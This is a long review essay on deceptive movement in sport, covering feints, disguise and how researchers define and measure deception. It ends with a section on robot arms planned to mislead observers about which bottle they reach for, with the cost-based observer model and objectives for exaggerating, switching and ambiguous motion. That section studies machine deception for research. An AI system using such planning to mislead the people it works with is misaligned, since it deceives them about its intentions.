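It is still unclear whether skilled players are harder to mislead or only quicker to recover. Warren-Westgate, Jackson and colleagues (2021), in *Earlier Detection Facilitates Skilled Responses to Deceptive Actions*, showed life-size videos to 38 players, who moved as if to make a tackle and then named the direction. Skilled and recreational players were about equally susceptible, although the skilled players detected the feint earlier. In *Effect of different evasion maneuvers on anticipation and visual behavior* (2018), 38 elite rugby league players did not anticipate runs significantly better than ten controls. With so few controls, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

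In a 2024 study, Warren-Westgate and colleagues compared 144 side-steps with 144 genuine changes of direction. In the period when defenders become misled, side-stepping attackers exaggerated the displacement of their centre of mass and turned their upper trunk less than in a genuine run. Both findings reverse the 2010 pattern. The honest signal may be honest only later in the run, so it makes more sense to label a movement honest or deceptive at a given moment than to label a part of the body.

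Lynch, Olivier and colleagues (2019), in *Detection of deceptive motions in rugby from visual motion cues*, showed observers the centre of mass on its own. They replayed movements from the same French recordings to seven expert players and nine novices in a room with images projected on its walls. The attacker appeared as a full body, as an 8 cm sphere marking the centre of mass, or as both together. The attacker's foot left the ground before the turn, and the display stopped 100, 200 or 300 milliseconds later. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for experts and novices combined.

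| Type of run | What observers saw | 100 ms | 200 ms | 300 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Full body | 97 | 97 | 99 |
| Honest | Sphere only | 61 | 83 | 95 |
| Deceptive | Full body | 28 | 60 | 77 |
| Deceptive | Sphere only | 33 | 10 | 9 |

Observers gradually recovered from the feint when they could see the full body, but when they could see only the sphere, seeing more misled them further. At 300 milliseconds, they expected the attacker to keep going in the apparent direction in 95% of honest runs and 91% of deceptive ones, so the supposedly honest signal, seen by itself, misled them in almost every deceptive run. Lynch and colleagues suggest that such a small sphere gave observers too little visual information and left them uncertain. But uncertain observers would have been right in about 50% of deceptive runs, not 9%.

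Experts lost most of their advantage over novices when a sphere showing the centre of mass replaced the full body. Averaged over the three stops, experts' accuracy on deceptive runs fell from 75% to 20%, while novices' fell from 40% to 15%. Adding the sphere to the full body did not help novices. Experts may still use the centre of mass, perhaps by comparing its movement with that of the shoulders and feet, but they need more than the centre of mass alone.

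### Judging a run and moving to stop it

A defender in a match has to move, possibly before being sure which way the attacker will go. Brault and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which 12 professionals and 12 novices watched the virtual runs without interruption and moved up to three metres to either side to intercept the attacker. Each person faced 60 runs, 40 of them deceptive.

The professionals waited about 268 milliseconds before moving and the novices about 193. On deceptive runs, the professionals first moved in the wrong direction in 68 of 480 trials (14.2%) and the novices in 201 of 480 (41.9%). The professionals also finished closer to the attacker, just under 50 cm away on average, compared with about 71 cm for the novices.

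The number of deceptions we count depends heavily on which of the observer's responses we use. At the 100-millisecond stop, novices had misjudged about 76 of every 100 side-steps, but novices who could choose when to move first moved in the wrong direction on only about 42 of every 100. Some of this gap probably arises because they had seen more of the run by the time they moved. Some may come from defenders who expected the false direction but had not yet acted on it, like the guard who takes no step towards the door he wrongly expects.

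The opposite error is also possible, because a defender may see through a feint and still be unable to stop their own reaction. Wickemeyer, Güldenpenning and Weigelt studied this in *The limits of action control for deceptive actions in sports* (2025), using the basketball pump fake, in which a player starts a shot to make the defender jump and then pulls the ball back. They asked 21 sport students to jump and hit a buzzer on the ceiling at the moment a player in a video released the ball. In a quarter of the trials, the video paused and ran backwards to imitate a fake, and the students had to stay down.

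The students could stop themselves half the time if the fake became visible 462 milliseconds before the expected release, and less often if it came later. In an earlier experiment in which people only had to lift a finger, the figure was 177 milliseconds. So a defender who jumps was preparing to block a shot, but may no longer have believed in the shot when they left the ground.

### Runs chosen because they had worked

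Brault and colleagues selected the eight side-steps in their virtual-reality experiments from those that had made the real defender's centre of mass move at least 5 cm in the wrong direction. This criterion defines deception by the defender's response, and a shorter or longer cut-off distance could have changed which runs were included.

The rule has advantages. Cameras can measure a 5 cm shift, so nobody has to judge whether the movement looked deceptive. The label also depends on how the movement affected a defender trying to stop the attacker in an actual duel. The researchers wanted to know how observers see through effective feints, so it was sensible to start with feints that had worked.

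But the sample then excludes failed feints. The 2010 study included them and found that attackers exaggerated their foot, head and upper-trunk movements in both effective and ineffective side-steps, so a researcher who defined deception by those exaggerations would count both. Mausehund, Bieri and Krosshaug (2026) point out in *Fake-cut maneuvers* that the size of any single body movement could not explain why some of the 2010 feints succeeded. A sample of only successful feints cannot help explain this either, because it has no failures for comparison.

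Whether a run is labelled deceptive also depends on the defender. If one defender leans 6 cm the wrong way and another leans only 3 cm against an identical run, the run is deceptive in the first duel but not in the second. In the replays, the same eight side-steps misled novices about 76% of the time at 100 milliseconds, but professionals only about 18%.

A defender's response depends on how much a mistake would matter, as well as on skill. In a study of French boxing that Güldenpenning and colleagues review, more skilled boxers reacted to feints as if they were real attacks more often than less skilled boxers did. Warren-West and Jackson suggest this could be because failing to respond to a real attack has serious consequences. If so, a boxer could reasonably react to a punch they think is probably a feint, and a response-based rule would count the feint as a successful deception.

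The rule also doesn't establish that the feint caused the shift. The defender might have moved that way anyway, like the guard who would have gone left whatever the woman did. A baseline of honest runs, in which the attacker makes no feint, would show how often defenders move 5 cm the wrong way. The replays are a partial check, because the selected runs also misled novices who had not taken part in the original duels.

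Finally, every side-step the novices saw had already fooled someone, so we cannot infer from their 24.5% accuracy how often side-steps in general fool beginners. The comparison between professionals and novices is safer, since both groups watched the same runs.

### Keeping the feints that fail

Other researchers have labelled feints without requiring each one to succeed. Warren-West and Jackson asked their attackers to side-step and then chose clips by running speed, angle of approach and technique. This method can include feints that would have failed against a real defender, but it favours those that look good to an experimenter.

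In *Skilled deceivers are better action perceivers and vice versa*, 14 skilled players performed side-steps and honest runs towards a camera, and eight equally skilled observers tried to predict each runner's direction from videos that stopped early. The researchers gave each attacker a deception score based on the observers' accuracy and used the scores to divide the players into high and low groups. In *You can't con a conman*, 18 players watched their own side-steps six months after filming and predicted them no better than eight other players did.

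Mausehund and colleagues relied on coaches' ratings instead. They recorded 96 handball players feinting past a stationary defender, and asked each player's coach how good the player was at beating defenders this way. The 49 players with the better ratings leaned their heads further against the direction of the final cut (16.5 degrees compared with 12.4), but did not rotate their upper bodies significantly more. They were also faster and spent less time with the foot on the ground. Coaches can draw on years of watching players succeed and fail in matches, but a good rating may reflect speed as much as deception. Each rating also covers a player rather than a single feint, so we can't use it to identify which feints misled anyone.

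Counts from live play come closer to showing how often feints work. *Shot fakes as an indicator of successful offense in basketball* reports that 73% of shot fakes in professional games were successful and gave the attacker an advantage. If the study had counted only the fakes that worked, as the 5 cm rule does for side-steps, it would have left out 27 of every 100 and found a success rate of 100%. The 73% still doesn't measure how misleading the movement itself is, because players choose when to fake and may save it for a defender who looks ready to jump.

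Laboratory work on the same movement suggests why it succeeds so often. In *Shot deception in basketball*, 15 expert and 16 novice players watched life-sized videos that stopped at one of three moments up to the release of the ball. Accuracy on fakes fell from 47% at the first stop, which is close to guessing, to 24% at the last. Observers had too little information early in the movement, and the later part misled them. Experts' accuracy fell later than novices'.

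Even a complete count of successes and failures treats each feint as a separate event. *Deceptive actions in combat sports*, an article from August 2026, argues that a feint's value lies in how it changes the exchanges that follow. A boxer might ignore a feint and then hesitate when a real punch comes a few seconds later. Any test of the boxer's immediate response would count the feint as a failure, even though it helped the opponent land the punch.

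## Whether deception requires intent, and the tennis serve nobody can read

An observer can fail to predict a movement even when it contains no feint. Pete Sampras won the US Open tennis title in September 1990 with a serve that opponents reportedly found very hard to read. Stevenson (1990), in *The Mechanics Behind a Big Serve*, quotes Sampras's former coach, Pete Fischer, on a drill in which Fischer called the serve he wanted only after Sampras had tossed the ball. Fischer said the drill was why "nobody is able to read his serve".

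*You can learn the Secrets of my Serve* (Sampras and McNab, 1997) describes the same drill from the player's side. Fischer waited until the toss was at its highest point, then asked for a flat serve, a slice or a kick, which clears the net in a higher arc. To do this, Sampras had to toss the ball the same way for all three. He had nothing to conceal during the drill, because he didn't yet know which serve he would hit, but he kept the same toss in matches, when he did know.

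Sampras's serve was not perfectly uniform, as he admitted tossing the ball slightly further left for the kick, which he used as a second serve. Still, if his opponents could not tell where the ball was going until he hit it, his movement hid true information, so it looks like disguise. It is less clear whether a player can disguise a serve without trying to.

### Deception as a deliberate change of movement

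Raffan and colleagues define deception as deliberately altering one's actions in an attempt to impair an observer's ability to anticipate their true outcome. Both deceit and disguise require this attempt, so an athlete who moves in her usual way, without trying to hide anything, is not disguising her movement, however hard it is to read.

They adapted the definition from Interpersonal Deception Theory, which the communication researchers David Buller and Judee Burgoon set out in 1996 to explain deception in conversation. The theory treats deception as an act intended to change how the other person interprets something. A speaker can do this by falsification (saying something untrue), concealment (leaving out the truth) or equivocation (avoiding the point). In *Interpersonal deception*, Buller, Burgoon and colleagues present such forms as different ways of strategically controlling the information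 in a message.

Raffan and colleagues turn falsification into deceit and concealment into disguise. They leave out equivocation because a competitor can hardly avoid the contest. The theory assumes that people in conversation expect each other to be truthful, but athletes expect their opponents to try to fool them.

*Deceptive realities*, by Burgoon, Buller and colleagues, discusses how deceivers, their targets and onlookers can reach different views of the same exchange. In sport, Raffan and colleagues settle such disagreements by adopting the actor's view. Others in the field had already included intent in their definitions. Kunde, Skirde and Weigelt (2011) defined feints as movements made to intentionally misinform an opponent, and thought that only humans from about the age of four deceive intentionally. On that view, the plover's broken-wing display is not intentional deception, although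 the signalling definitions count it as deception.

### Which observer, and which cut-off

Raffan and colleagues rely on intent because a definition based on observers' failures would require choosing an observer and a cut-off, and they see no good way to choose either. Suppose we called a serve disguised whenever opponents failed to anticipate it. In an invented example, three players watch replays of one player's serves, stopped as the racket meets the ball, and say whether each serve will go left or right. A beginner is right 55% of the time, a club player 70% and a professional 90%. If "disguised" means that the observer is right less than 60% of the time, the serves are disguised from the beginner only. If it means less than 75%, the same serves are disguised from the club player too.

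This is a good argument against calling a serve disguised without saying from whom, but a weaker one against using observers at all, because a researcher can name the observer and the cut-off and report results for several of each. A definition based on intent also needs a cut-off. Raffan and colleagues contrast disguised actions with an actor's regular ones, but no two serves are exactly alike, so anyone checking for a deliberate alteration has to decide how large a difference matters.

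Defining deception by intent has a practical advantage, because the label stays the same whoever is watching. A researcher who knows what the actor was trying to do can also assign the label before showing the movement to anyone.

### Four cases

Raffan and colleagues test their definition on four awkward cases, beginning with Sampras's serve. They doubt that he was deliberately hiding anything each time he served as an adult, so they conclude that the serve was not deceptive, though they admit the case is difficult.

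In the second case, a penalty taker loses balance and happens to send the goalkeeper the wrong way. This is an honest mistake, not deception, although a deliberate feint could look identical on film. Signalling definitions that require a systematic benefit would probably also exclude the slip, but because kickers rarely gain from losing their balance, not because the slip was unintended.

The third case is a feint that fools nobody, perhaps because the actor is still learning. It counts as deception because the actor meant to mislead. A feint can also fail because the observer is too inexperienced to be fooled. In the boxing study, experts reacted to 47% of feints, intermediate boxers to 30% and beginners to 23% (Cancer, Pirola and colleagues, 2024, *Influence of sport expertise in facilitating and inhibiting the recognition*). If we count reactions, the feints deceived experts about twice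 as often as beginners. Counting attempts would make every feint deceptive, but the total wouldn't show whether feinting works.

The last case is a truthful movement that the actor deliberately exaggerates. In 2012 Nicholas Smeeton and Mark Williams filmed ordinary penalty kicks, deceitful ones, and ones exaggerated in the direction the ball really went. Observers predicted the exaggerated kicks best and with the most confidence, and the deceitful ones worst. Smeeton and Williams called the exaggerated kicks non-deceptive, but Raffan and colleagues call them deceptive because the kickers deliberately altered their movements to change what observers perceived.

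That verdict is hard to reconcile with their own definition, which requires an attempt to *impair* anticipation. The exaggerated kicks made anticipation easier, and an instruction to exaggerate gives a kicker no reason to try to make it harder. The kicks count as deception only under the looser wording of Interpersonal Deception Theory, in which altering the observer's interpretation is enough. Raffan and colleagues compare them to a footballer turning a small trip into a dramatic fall to win a foul. But the fall misleads the referee about how hard the contact was, while the exaggerated kick shows the goalkeeper where the ball is going.

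A better example for them is a kicker who exaggerates an accurate cue for a while so that the goalkeeper learns to trust it, then uses the same cue to mislead. The early kicks would then be part of a plan to deceive, even though each one informed the goalkeeper correctly.

The 2006 definition by Jackson and colleagues covers only false information that fools the observer, so it leads to different answers. The table applies both definitions as worded.

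| Movement | Deceptive for Raffan and colleagues? | Deceptive for Jackson and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampras's serve | No | No |
| Slip that sends the goalkeeper the wrong way | No | Yes |
| Feint that fools nobody | Yes | No |
| Exaggerated truthful kick | Yes | No |

Two cases count as deception under one definition and one case does under the other, with no case counting under both. In 2019, Jackson and Cañal-Bruland proposed treating deception as a kind of disguise. Their scheme need not change which cases count as deception, but it raises the number of *disguised* movements because every successful feint also counts as disguised.

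### Habit, and the coach's part in the serve

Sampras's own words partly support the verdict on his serve. In 1997 he said that after many years of the drill he was no longer conscious of the technique he used for each type of serve. But in The Tennis Space's *How to disguise your serve* (2013), he advised players to start practising disguise as early as possible. He had done so as a child, until "my muscles had those memories", and he thought keeping an opponent guessing was worth a lot. He had retired by then, so this may be partly hindsight, but it suggests that he knew what the habit was for and was glad to have it, even if he didn't think about it at each toss.

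The timing of the intent therefore matters. A woman who sets a timer to switch on her lamps while she is away means to make burglars think someone is home. She still deceives them on a night when she has forgotten about the timer. If her earlier intent is enough, it could also be enough for a player who trained himself to serve in a way opponents can't read. Raffan and colleagues instead look for intent at the moment of the serve.

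Under their rule, a junior player deceives her opponents if she concentrates on keeping her toss the same so that they cannot tell where she will serve. If she makes the same toss ten years later without thinking about it, she is no longer deceiving them, even though the serve may look the same on film and fool just as many people. Nobody could say exactly when it stopped being deceptive, so someone counting her deceptive serves would need a cut-off for how automatic a movement can become before it no longer counts.

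Fischer's intent is much clearer, since he linked the drill to opponents' failure to read the serve. That seems to make him the deceiver, although he was not on court and had parted from Sampras before the 1990 final. Strictly, though, he doesn't fit the definition either, because it concerns actors who alter their own movements. Either Fischer deceived opponents through Sampras's movements, or nobody deceived them, even though the serve kept them guessing as both men had wanted.

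Clothing raises a similar problem. Raffan and colleagues describe a study in which footballers took honest penalties in plain or patterned shirts. When the shirts were patterned, skilled observers lost some of their advantage over less skilled ones. The kickers had not altered their movements, so any intent to hide information belonged to whoever chose the shirts.

Ramsey and colleagues believe that experts habitually disguise their movements. As support, they cite a basketball study in which skilled attackers began a drive with a smaller forward movement of the leading foot, which gave less away, although nobody had told them to disguise anything.

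Ramsey and colleagues describe deception in terms of what a movement invites the opponent to do. In ecological psychology, an *affordance* is an opportunity for action that a situation offers someone, and a deceptive movement offers a misleading one. For example, a defender sees what looks like a chance to intercept, takes it, and ends up worse placed. This account relies more on the interaction between the players and less on the actor's intent. By itself, it would not distinguish a feint from an accidental slip, which can offer a goalkeeper the same misleading chance to dive. But Ramsey and colleagues also refer to conveying a false intention, so the actor's mind still has some role in their account.

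### Lifting a light box as if it were heavy

Researchers who can't read an actor's intent from a recording can try to assign it by telling the actor what to do. Sverker Runeson and Gunilla Frykholm did this in 1983. They filmed people lifting boxes of 6.5, about 11 and 19 kg, and then had them lift a 4 kg box as though it had each of those weights. Observers saw only patches of light marking the lifters' bodies, with no faces and no visible strain. The observers judged whether each lift was faked and estimated the weight of the box. If they thought it was faked, they also estimated the weight the lifter was pretending to lift.

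According to *Using kinematics to perceive expectations and deception* (2025), observers spotted more of the faked lifts as the pretended weight increased. On these lifts, their estimates of the pretended weight rose with the weight the lifter had been told to imitate, while their estimates of the real weight stayed roughly level. Observers could often see both what the lifter wanted them to believe and something close to the truth.

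Observers did overestimate the real weight of the 4 kg box. This could mean that a fake can mislead people somewhat even when they recognise it. But the honest lifts all used heavier boxes, so observers may have overestimated this one just because it was light.

Some parts of a lift are easier to fake than others. The psychologist Geoffrey Bingham explains that lifters can choose to raise a box slowly to make it look heavy, so Runeson and Frykholm did not count speed as reliable evidence of weight. They pointed instead to how lifters lean to keep their balance. A person holding 19 kg in front of her has to lean back against the load, and she may topple if she leans that far with 4 kg. The rugby attacker's centre of mass is similarly hard to fake.

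These results weaken the objection that intent is invisible in a movement, and another of Runeson and Frykholm's experiments weakens it further. Observers watched film of lifters who knew the weight of a box walking up to it, and the film stopped just before the lift. Three observers judged every weight correctly and two others made one mistake each, so the lifters' expectations were visible before the box had any effect on them.

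Faked lifts may still be easier to detect than feints in sport. The lifters were not trained deceivers, and the patches of light removed some of the ways they could deceive. *The Perception of Deceptive Information Can Be Enhanced by Training* (Ryu, Abernethy and colleagues, 2018) describes earlier work in which dots of light fooled badminton players less than ordinary video of the same shots did, perhaps because video also shows the face and the direction of gaze.

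### The honest mistake in a laboratory

A lifter who is faking and a lifter who has been misinformed about an object's weight both move in ways that do not suit the object. Finisguerra, Amoruso and colleagues (2016) compared the two in *Dissociated Representations of Deceptive Intentions and Kinematic Adaptations*. They filmed two people lifting identical-looking cubes that weighed 100 or 550 grams. On some lifts, the lifters knew the weight and either lifted honestly or pretended that the cube was the other one. On others, the experimenters gave them the wrong weight, and they tried to lift honestly but had to adjust once the cube left the table. These misinformed lifts resemble the penalty taker's slip, because the movement may mislead an observer even though the actor does not intend it to.

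Lifting time did not distinguish faked lifts from misinformed ones. With the heavy cube, both took longer than honest lifts, so a deception score based on lifting time would count honest mistakes as deception. But fakers bent the wrist inwards as they reached, while honest and misinformed lifters extended it. Fakers also closed the finger and thumb less during the lift.

The evidence for a visible sign of intent is weak, though. It comes from 36 clips of two people, the wrist result only just reached statistical significance, and the lifters always made their faked lifts in the second block of filming. Even a reliable difference in the wrist would show only how these people fake the weight of a cube, which would not help us recognise a faked serve.

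The researchers also applied a magnetic pulse to the part of the brain that controls the hand in 16 observers as they watched the clips. They measured the resulting twitch in two muscles, which shows how excitable the pathway from brain to muscle is at that moment. Compared with honest lifts, faked lifts increased this excitability in both muscles, while misinformed lifts reduced it only in the hand muscle that lifters use to adjust to an unexpected weight. Finisguerra and colleagues suggest that observers process the actor's intention separately from the details of the movement. Because the faked lifts also looked different, the observers may have been responding to the movement in both cases.

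### What an instruction settles

Telling actors when to deceive lets researchers label each movement without relying on the observers they are testing, and record honest and deceptive movements by the same people. It doesn't guarantee that the actors deceive well. Ryu and colleagues asked five highly skilled badminton players to hit some shots without deception and others using any trick they would use in a match. A coach and a scientist who worked with the players checked each shot, and only shots that met the requirements went into the test. This is a sensible precaution, but it brings back the question of which observer counts, because the coach and the scientist could reject a shot whatever the player had intended.

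Cancer and colleagues asked a professional sailor to perform tacks, in which the boat turns through the wind, and feints, in which the preparations are similar but the boat carries straight on. They kept 42 of 100 videos, using criteria such as framing and picture quality, which should not favour the more convincing feints. Sailors identified the manoeuvres best and tennis players worst. But the same professional performed every manoeuvre, so the results may depend on how he feints.

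The wording of an instruction also affects what it establishes about the actor's intent. "Lift this as if it weighed 19 kg" gives the actor a false impression to create. "Exaggerate the kick" specifies only a movement, which is one reason the truthful exaggerated kicks are so hard to classify. A player told to "hit it without deception" may still conceal the shot out of habit, without noticing.

Researchers who script deception also decide when it happens. Ramsey and colleagues note that experiments have tended to use equal numbers of deceptive and honest trials. When a 2018 study let penalty takers choose, they deceived in only 14% of trials, and part of their skill may have been in choosing when. In 64% of trials the run-up was neutral, pointing towards the middle of the goal, although the kickers shot in several directions. If neutral run-ups count as disguise, and none occurred in the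 trials already counted as deceptive, the share of deceptive penalties rises from 14% to 78%. Under Raffan and colleagues' definition, the share could be anywhere between those figures, depending on how often kickers chose a neutral run-up to hide something.

### Allowing people to deceive

A reaching game gives actors a similar choice under tighter control. In an early version, Cormiea, Vaziri-Pashkam and Nakayama (2015, *Unconscious perception of an opponent's goal*) told one player, the Attacker, over headphones which target to tap, so they knew where each reach was meant to end, whatever path the finger took. Filina and Vaziri-Pashkam (2026, *Predicting Actions of a Feinting Opponent*) added the option to deceive. Two people sat across a table from each other, each with a starting point and two targets. The Attacker had to hit the left or right target, and the other player, the Blocker,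 had to hit the same one as quickly as possible. Attackers had to go directly to the target on every trial in Control blocks, but in Deception blocks they could choose whether to mislead the Blocker.

Blockers reacted more slowly in Deception blocks but chose the correct target just as often. Filina and Vaziri-Pashkam conclude that Attackers successfully misdirected them. The delay could also have come from disguise, if Attackers held back information without suggesting the wrong target. Or Blockers may have waited because they expected tricks, which might have slowed their response even to a direct reach. False starts, where a Blocker moves towards the wrong target before correcting, would be better evidence of deceit than a delay. Researchers could count them, because sensors recorded the paths of the Blockers' fingers.

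Blockers also played against a moving dot that showed only the position of the Attacker's finger. They were slower than when they could see the Attacker's whole body, by about the same amount in both kinds of block. Seeing the rest of the body should have helped more in the Deception blocks if it exposed the finger's feints, and less if it mostly added to the deception.

Allowing Attackers to deceive makes the game more like sport, but it leaves researchers with no record of which reaches were meant to mislead. If an Attacker made 50 reaches in a Deception block, for example, she might have tried to mislead on 10 of them or on 40. The Control blocks provide an honest baseline for the same person, so researchers could pick out reaches that depart from it. They would then need to decide how large a departure counts as deception, and an Attacker who swerved may only have been slow to decide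 where to reach.

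## A robot reaching for one of two bottles

Researchers can look up how a robot arm chose its path, unlike with the Attackers in the reaching game, because the arm's software contains both the goal and the calculation that produced the movement. Dragan and colleagues programmed an arm to plan misleading reaches for one of two bottles. They define deceptive motion as motion that makes the observer believe the robot is not heading for its actual goal. To plan such motion, the robot needs a model of the observer.

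### Legible motion

The observer model came from research with the opposite aim. In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) wanted robots to work beside people on tasks such as clearing a table. They distinguish predictable motion, which matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, from legible motion, which lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently.

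Predictability and legibility can conflict. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that when two targets stand side by side, a straight reach is predictable but ambiguous. For much of its length, it would suit either target. A reach for the right-hand target that first swings out to the right is less predictable but more legible, since nobody would go that way to reach the left-hand one. To mislead, a robot can swing out to the left instead.

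### From the cost of a path to the probability of a goal

The observer model is based on the principle of rational action from psychology, which holds that people expect others to pursue their goals efficiently. A cost function, C, assigns lower numbers to more efficient paths. Dragan and Srinivasa assume that the probability of a path falls exponentially as its cost rises, so observers find a slightly inefficient path a little surprising and a very inefficient one much more so.

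To judge how well a partial path fits a goal, we take all the paths from the start to that goal and ask what share of their total probability belongs to those that begin with the movement seen so far. The exact share is hard to calculate, so Dragan and Srinivasa approximate it using only the cheapest ways to complete the movement. Bayes' rule then gives

P(G given the path so far) = (1/Z) × P(G) × exp[−C(S to Q) − V(Q to G)] / exp[−V(S to G)]

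where S is the start, Q is the robot's current position and G is a possible goal. C(S to Q) is the cost of the path so far, V(Q to G) is the lowest possible cost of going on from Q to G, and V(S to G) is the lowest possible cost of the whole trip. P(G) is the *prior*, the probability that the observer gave the goal before the robot moved. Z is a scaling factor that makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to one.

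The first two costs minus the third is the extra cost of reaching G by the route taken so far instead of the best route. The higher this extra cost, the less probable it is that G is the goal.

This example uses path length as the cost and measures distance in units of 10 cm. The robot's hand starts at (0, 0), the decoy bottle stands at (−3, 4), and the true goal is the bottle at (3, 4). Both bottles are 5 units from the start, and the observer initially thinks they are equally likely to be the goal. The table shows three positions the hand could reach by a straight line from the start.

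| Position of the hand | Extra cost of reaching the decoy | Extra cost of reaching the true goal | Probability of the true goal | Same, with half the weight on cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1.5, 2) | 0 | 2.42 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| (−3, 2) | 0.61 | 4.93 | 0.01 | 0.103 |
| (0, 2) | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At (−1.5, 2), the hand is halfway along the straight line to the decoy, so continuing to the decoy adds no extra distance. Turning to the true goal would make the whole trip 2.42 units longer than going straight there from the start. Since exp(0) is 1 and exp(−2.42) is about 0.089, the true goal has a probability of 0.089/1.089, or about 0.08.

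At (−3, 2), the hand has swung out beyond the line to the decoy, so its path is now inefficient even for reaching the decoy. But the path has become much more inefficient for reaching the true goal, and only the difference between the two inefficiencies matters. Exaggerating can therefore mislead the observer more than heading directly for the wrong bottle.

The cost of the movement so far is the same for both bottles, so it cancels out, and only the hand's current position affects the result. If the hand swings far to the left and then comes back to (0, 2), the true goal has a probability of 0.5, just as if the hand had gone there directly. A person who watched the swing would probably treat the two movements differently.

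The probability also depends on the observer's prior. If the observer had started out 90% sure of the true goal, perhaps because the robot usually takes that bottle, the probability of that goal at (−1.5, 2) would be 0.44 instead of 0.08.

### A cut-off that depends on the unit of length

Suppose we label a position deceptive if the true goal's probability there is below 0.1. The first two positions in the table qualify. Now suppose the observer expects the robot to be less efficient, which we can represent by halving the weight on cost. The first probability rises to 0.23 and the second to 0.103, so neither position counts as deceptive any more, even though the robot's movement is the same.

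The formula has no separate term for this weight, so the unit of length sets it. If we measured the same reach in units of 20 cm, every cost would halve and we would get the figures in the last column. Some later observer models make the weight explicit, such as the one in *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions*, which includes a parameter for how much inefficiency the observer expects.

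The spacing of the bottles also limits how low the true goal's probability can go. With path length as the cost and both bottles equally far from the start, the two extra costs can never differ by more than the distance between the bottles. The probability therefore cannot fall below about 0.0025 for bottles 60 cm apart, or about 0.12 for bottles 20 cm apart. With a cut-off of 0.1, no reach would count as deceptive at the 20 cm spacing.

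Dragan and colleagues used the squared velocity added up over the movement as their cost, rather than path length. This also makes a straight path the most efficient, but it penalizes long distances more heavily. If the rest of the reach takes one unit of time, and we include the factor of one half that Dragan and Srinivasa use, the lowest remaining cost is half the squared distance to the goal. At (−1.5, 2), the true goal's probability is then about 0.0001 in units of 10 cm and 0.095 in units of 20 cm. A cut-off chosen for one cost function may therefore make little sense for another.

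It is also unclear which cost function real observers assume. Dragan and Srinivasa found that people expected a disc on a screen and a human arm to move in a straight line, but did not expect this of a robot arm. When they asked five more people how the robot would reach for an object, each described a different path for a different reason. For example, one thought its large hand would knock over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. *SLOT-V* (2022) notes that earlier researchers wrote their observer models by hand, and proposes learning them from data instead.

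### Exaggerating, switching and ambiguous motion

With an observer model, the robot can search for a misleading path. It starts with the most efficient path to its actual goal and changes it in small steps, each improving the score on a chosen objective while avoiding obstacles. Dragan and colleagues give three such objectives, each summed over the whole movement.

For *exaggerating* motion, the robot maximises the decoy's probability:

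maximise ∫ P(decoy given the path up to t) dt

With only two possible goals, this is the same as minimising the probability of the actual goal. The resulting path swings out towards the decoy, as the hand does at (−3, 2). The swing comes from the mathematics alone, and nobody programmed it explicitly.

For *switching* motion, the robot maximises the probability of a goal that changes on a schedule, written σ(t):

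maximise ∫ P(σ(t) given the path up to t) dt

Dragan and colleagues chose the decoy for the first and third quarters of the movement and the actual goal for the second and fourth, so the path weaves from one side to the other.

For *ambiguous* motion, the robot keeps the two probabilities as close together as possible:

minimise ∫ |P(actual given the path up to t) − P(decoy given the path up to t)| dt

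This moves the hand up the middle, as in the example at (0, 2), and turns it toward one bottle only near the end. According to *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), some recent planners can vary a movement continuously from ambiguous to distinct, so a series of such movements has no obvious point where it stops hiding the goal.

A path that scores very well on these objectives may still fail to deceive people. In the worked example, a hand three metres to the left, at (−30, 2), would give the true goal a probability of 0.0025, the lowest so far. But a person who saw this might conclude that the robot was broken. The formula cannot represent that conclusion because it divides all the probability between the two bottles.

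Dragan and Srinivasa found evidence of this problem when they tested legible motion. They varied a limit on how inefficient the robot's path could be and asked 90 people what they thought the robot was doing. When the limit was 320 rather than 40, people believed more strongly that the robot was heading for neither object and were less confident about which object it was reaching for. A robot that tries to deceive by exaggerating its motion probably needs a similar limit.

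### The paths people drew

Before building their planner, Dragan and colleagues asked six people and a professional animator how a robot should deceive. The robot was a disc on a screen, with no eyes or face, and participants drew its path by placing points in 11 scenes. When the researchers first asked for a normal path to the goal, all participants drew a straight line, which fits the assumption that observers expect the robot to move efficiently.

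In the scenes with two goals, 67% of the deceptive paths (69% later in the article) exaggerated towards the other goal. Another 14% switched between the goals, about 5% were ambiguous, and 7% went to the other goal in the normal way before moving on to the real one. These percentages are only a rough guide to what people think works best, because participants said they changed strategy between scenes to try something new.

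In a later study, six people reached for real objects on a table. Three exaggerated their movements towards the wrong object, similar to the motion the robot's planner had produced. One first lined up the hand with the wrong object, and another relied mostly on the torso. The sixth moved normally towards the wrong object, arguing that an opponent in a game would find an exaggerated movement suspicious.

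### Testing the paths on observers

The researchers then tested whether these paths misled anyone. They made videos of four paths: one drawn by a participant, one from the animator, one from the planner, and a straight path to the actual goal as an honest baseline. Each video stopped at one of three moments. 234 people each watched one clip, guessed which goal the robot was heading for and rated their confidence.

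All three deceptive paths misled people significantly more than the straight one, except that by the last stop 65% of viewers could tell where the planner's path was going. All three worked very well at the middle stop. The participant's path, which hovered around the wrong goal before leaving it, worked best near the end, better even than the animator's.

Hovering is hard to explain with the observer model. The cost of the motion so far cancels out, so the formula gives the same result for a robot that rushed to its current position and one that circled or paused on the way. The people who drew paths thought timing mattered but disagreed about how to use it. Most wanted the robot to dart to the real goal at the end, before anyone could react, while others suggested moving slowly throughout to look unsure. Dragan and colleagues leave this kind of timing to future work.

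Next, 313 people each watched one video of an exaggerating, switching or ambiguous path, stopped at one of six moments. As the formula predicted, exaggerating misled people most. Ambiguous motion came second and switching third, and all the differences were significant.

The result for the ambiguous path is the most useful for telling deceit from disguise. The formula gives each goal a probability of about one half, as though every viewer were undecided. Many were unsure, but a surprisingly large number said confidently that the robot was "clearly" heading for one of the goals, although it was moving straight up the middle. Those who picked the wrong goal held a false belief, even though the path had given them no reason to prefer that goal. The path is therefore disguise if we classify it by the formula, but if we ask each viewer, we find that it deceived some of them.

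The arm was a harder test, because it has seven joints and can suggest a goal with its elbow or wrist as well as its hand. When 120 people judged either a deceptive or a straight reach by the real arm, the deceptive reach misled people far more than the straight one. Some said the first movement would have been an inefficient way to reach the other bottle, which is close to the reasoning in the formula. When the arm finally turned towards its actual goal, some said it was only adjusting its angle to grasp the first bottle.

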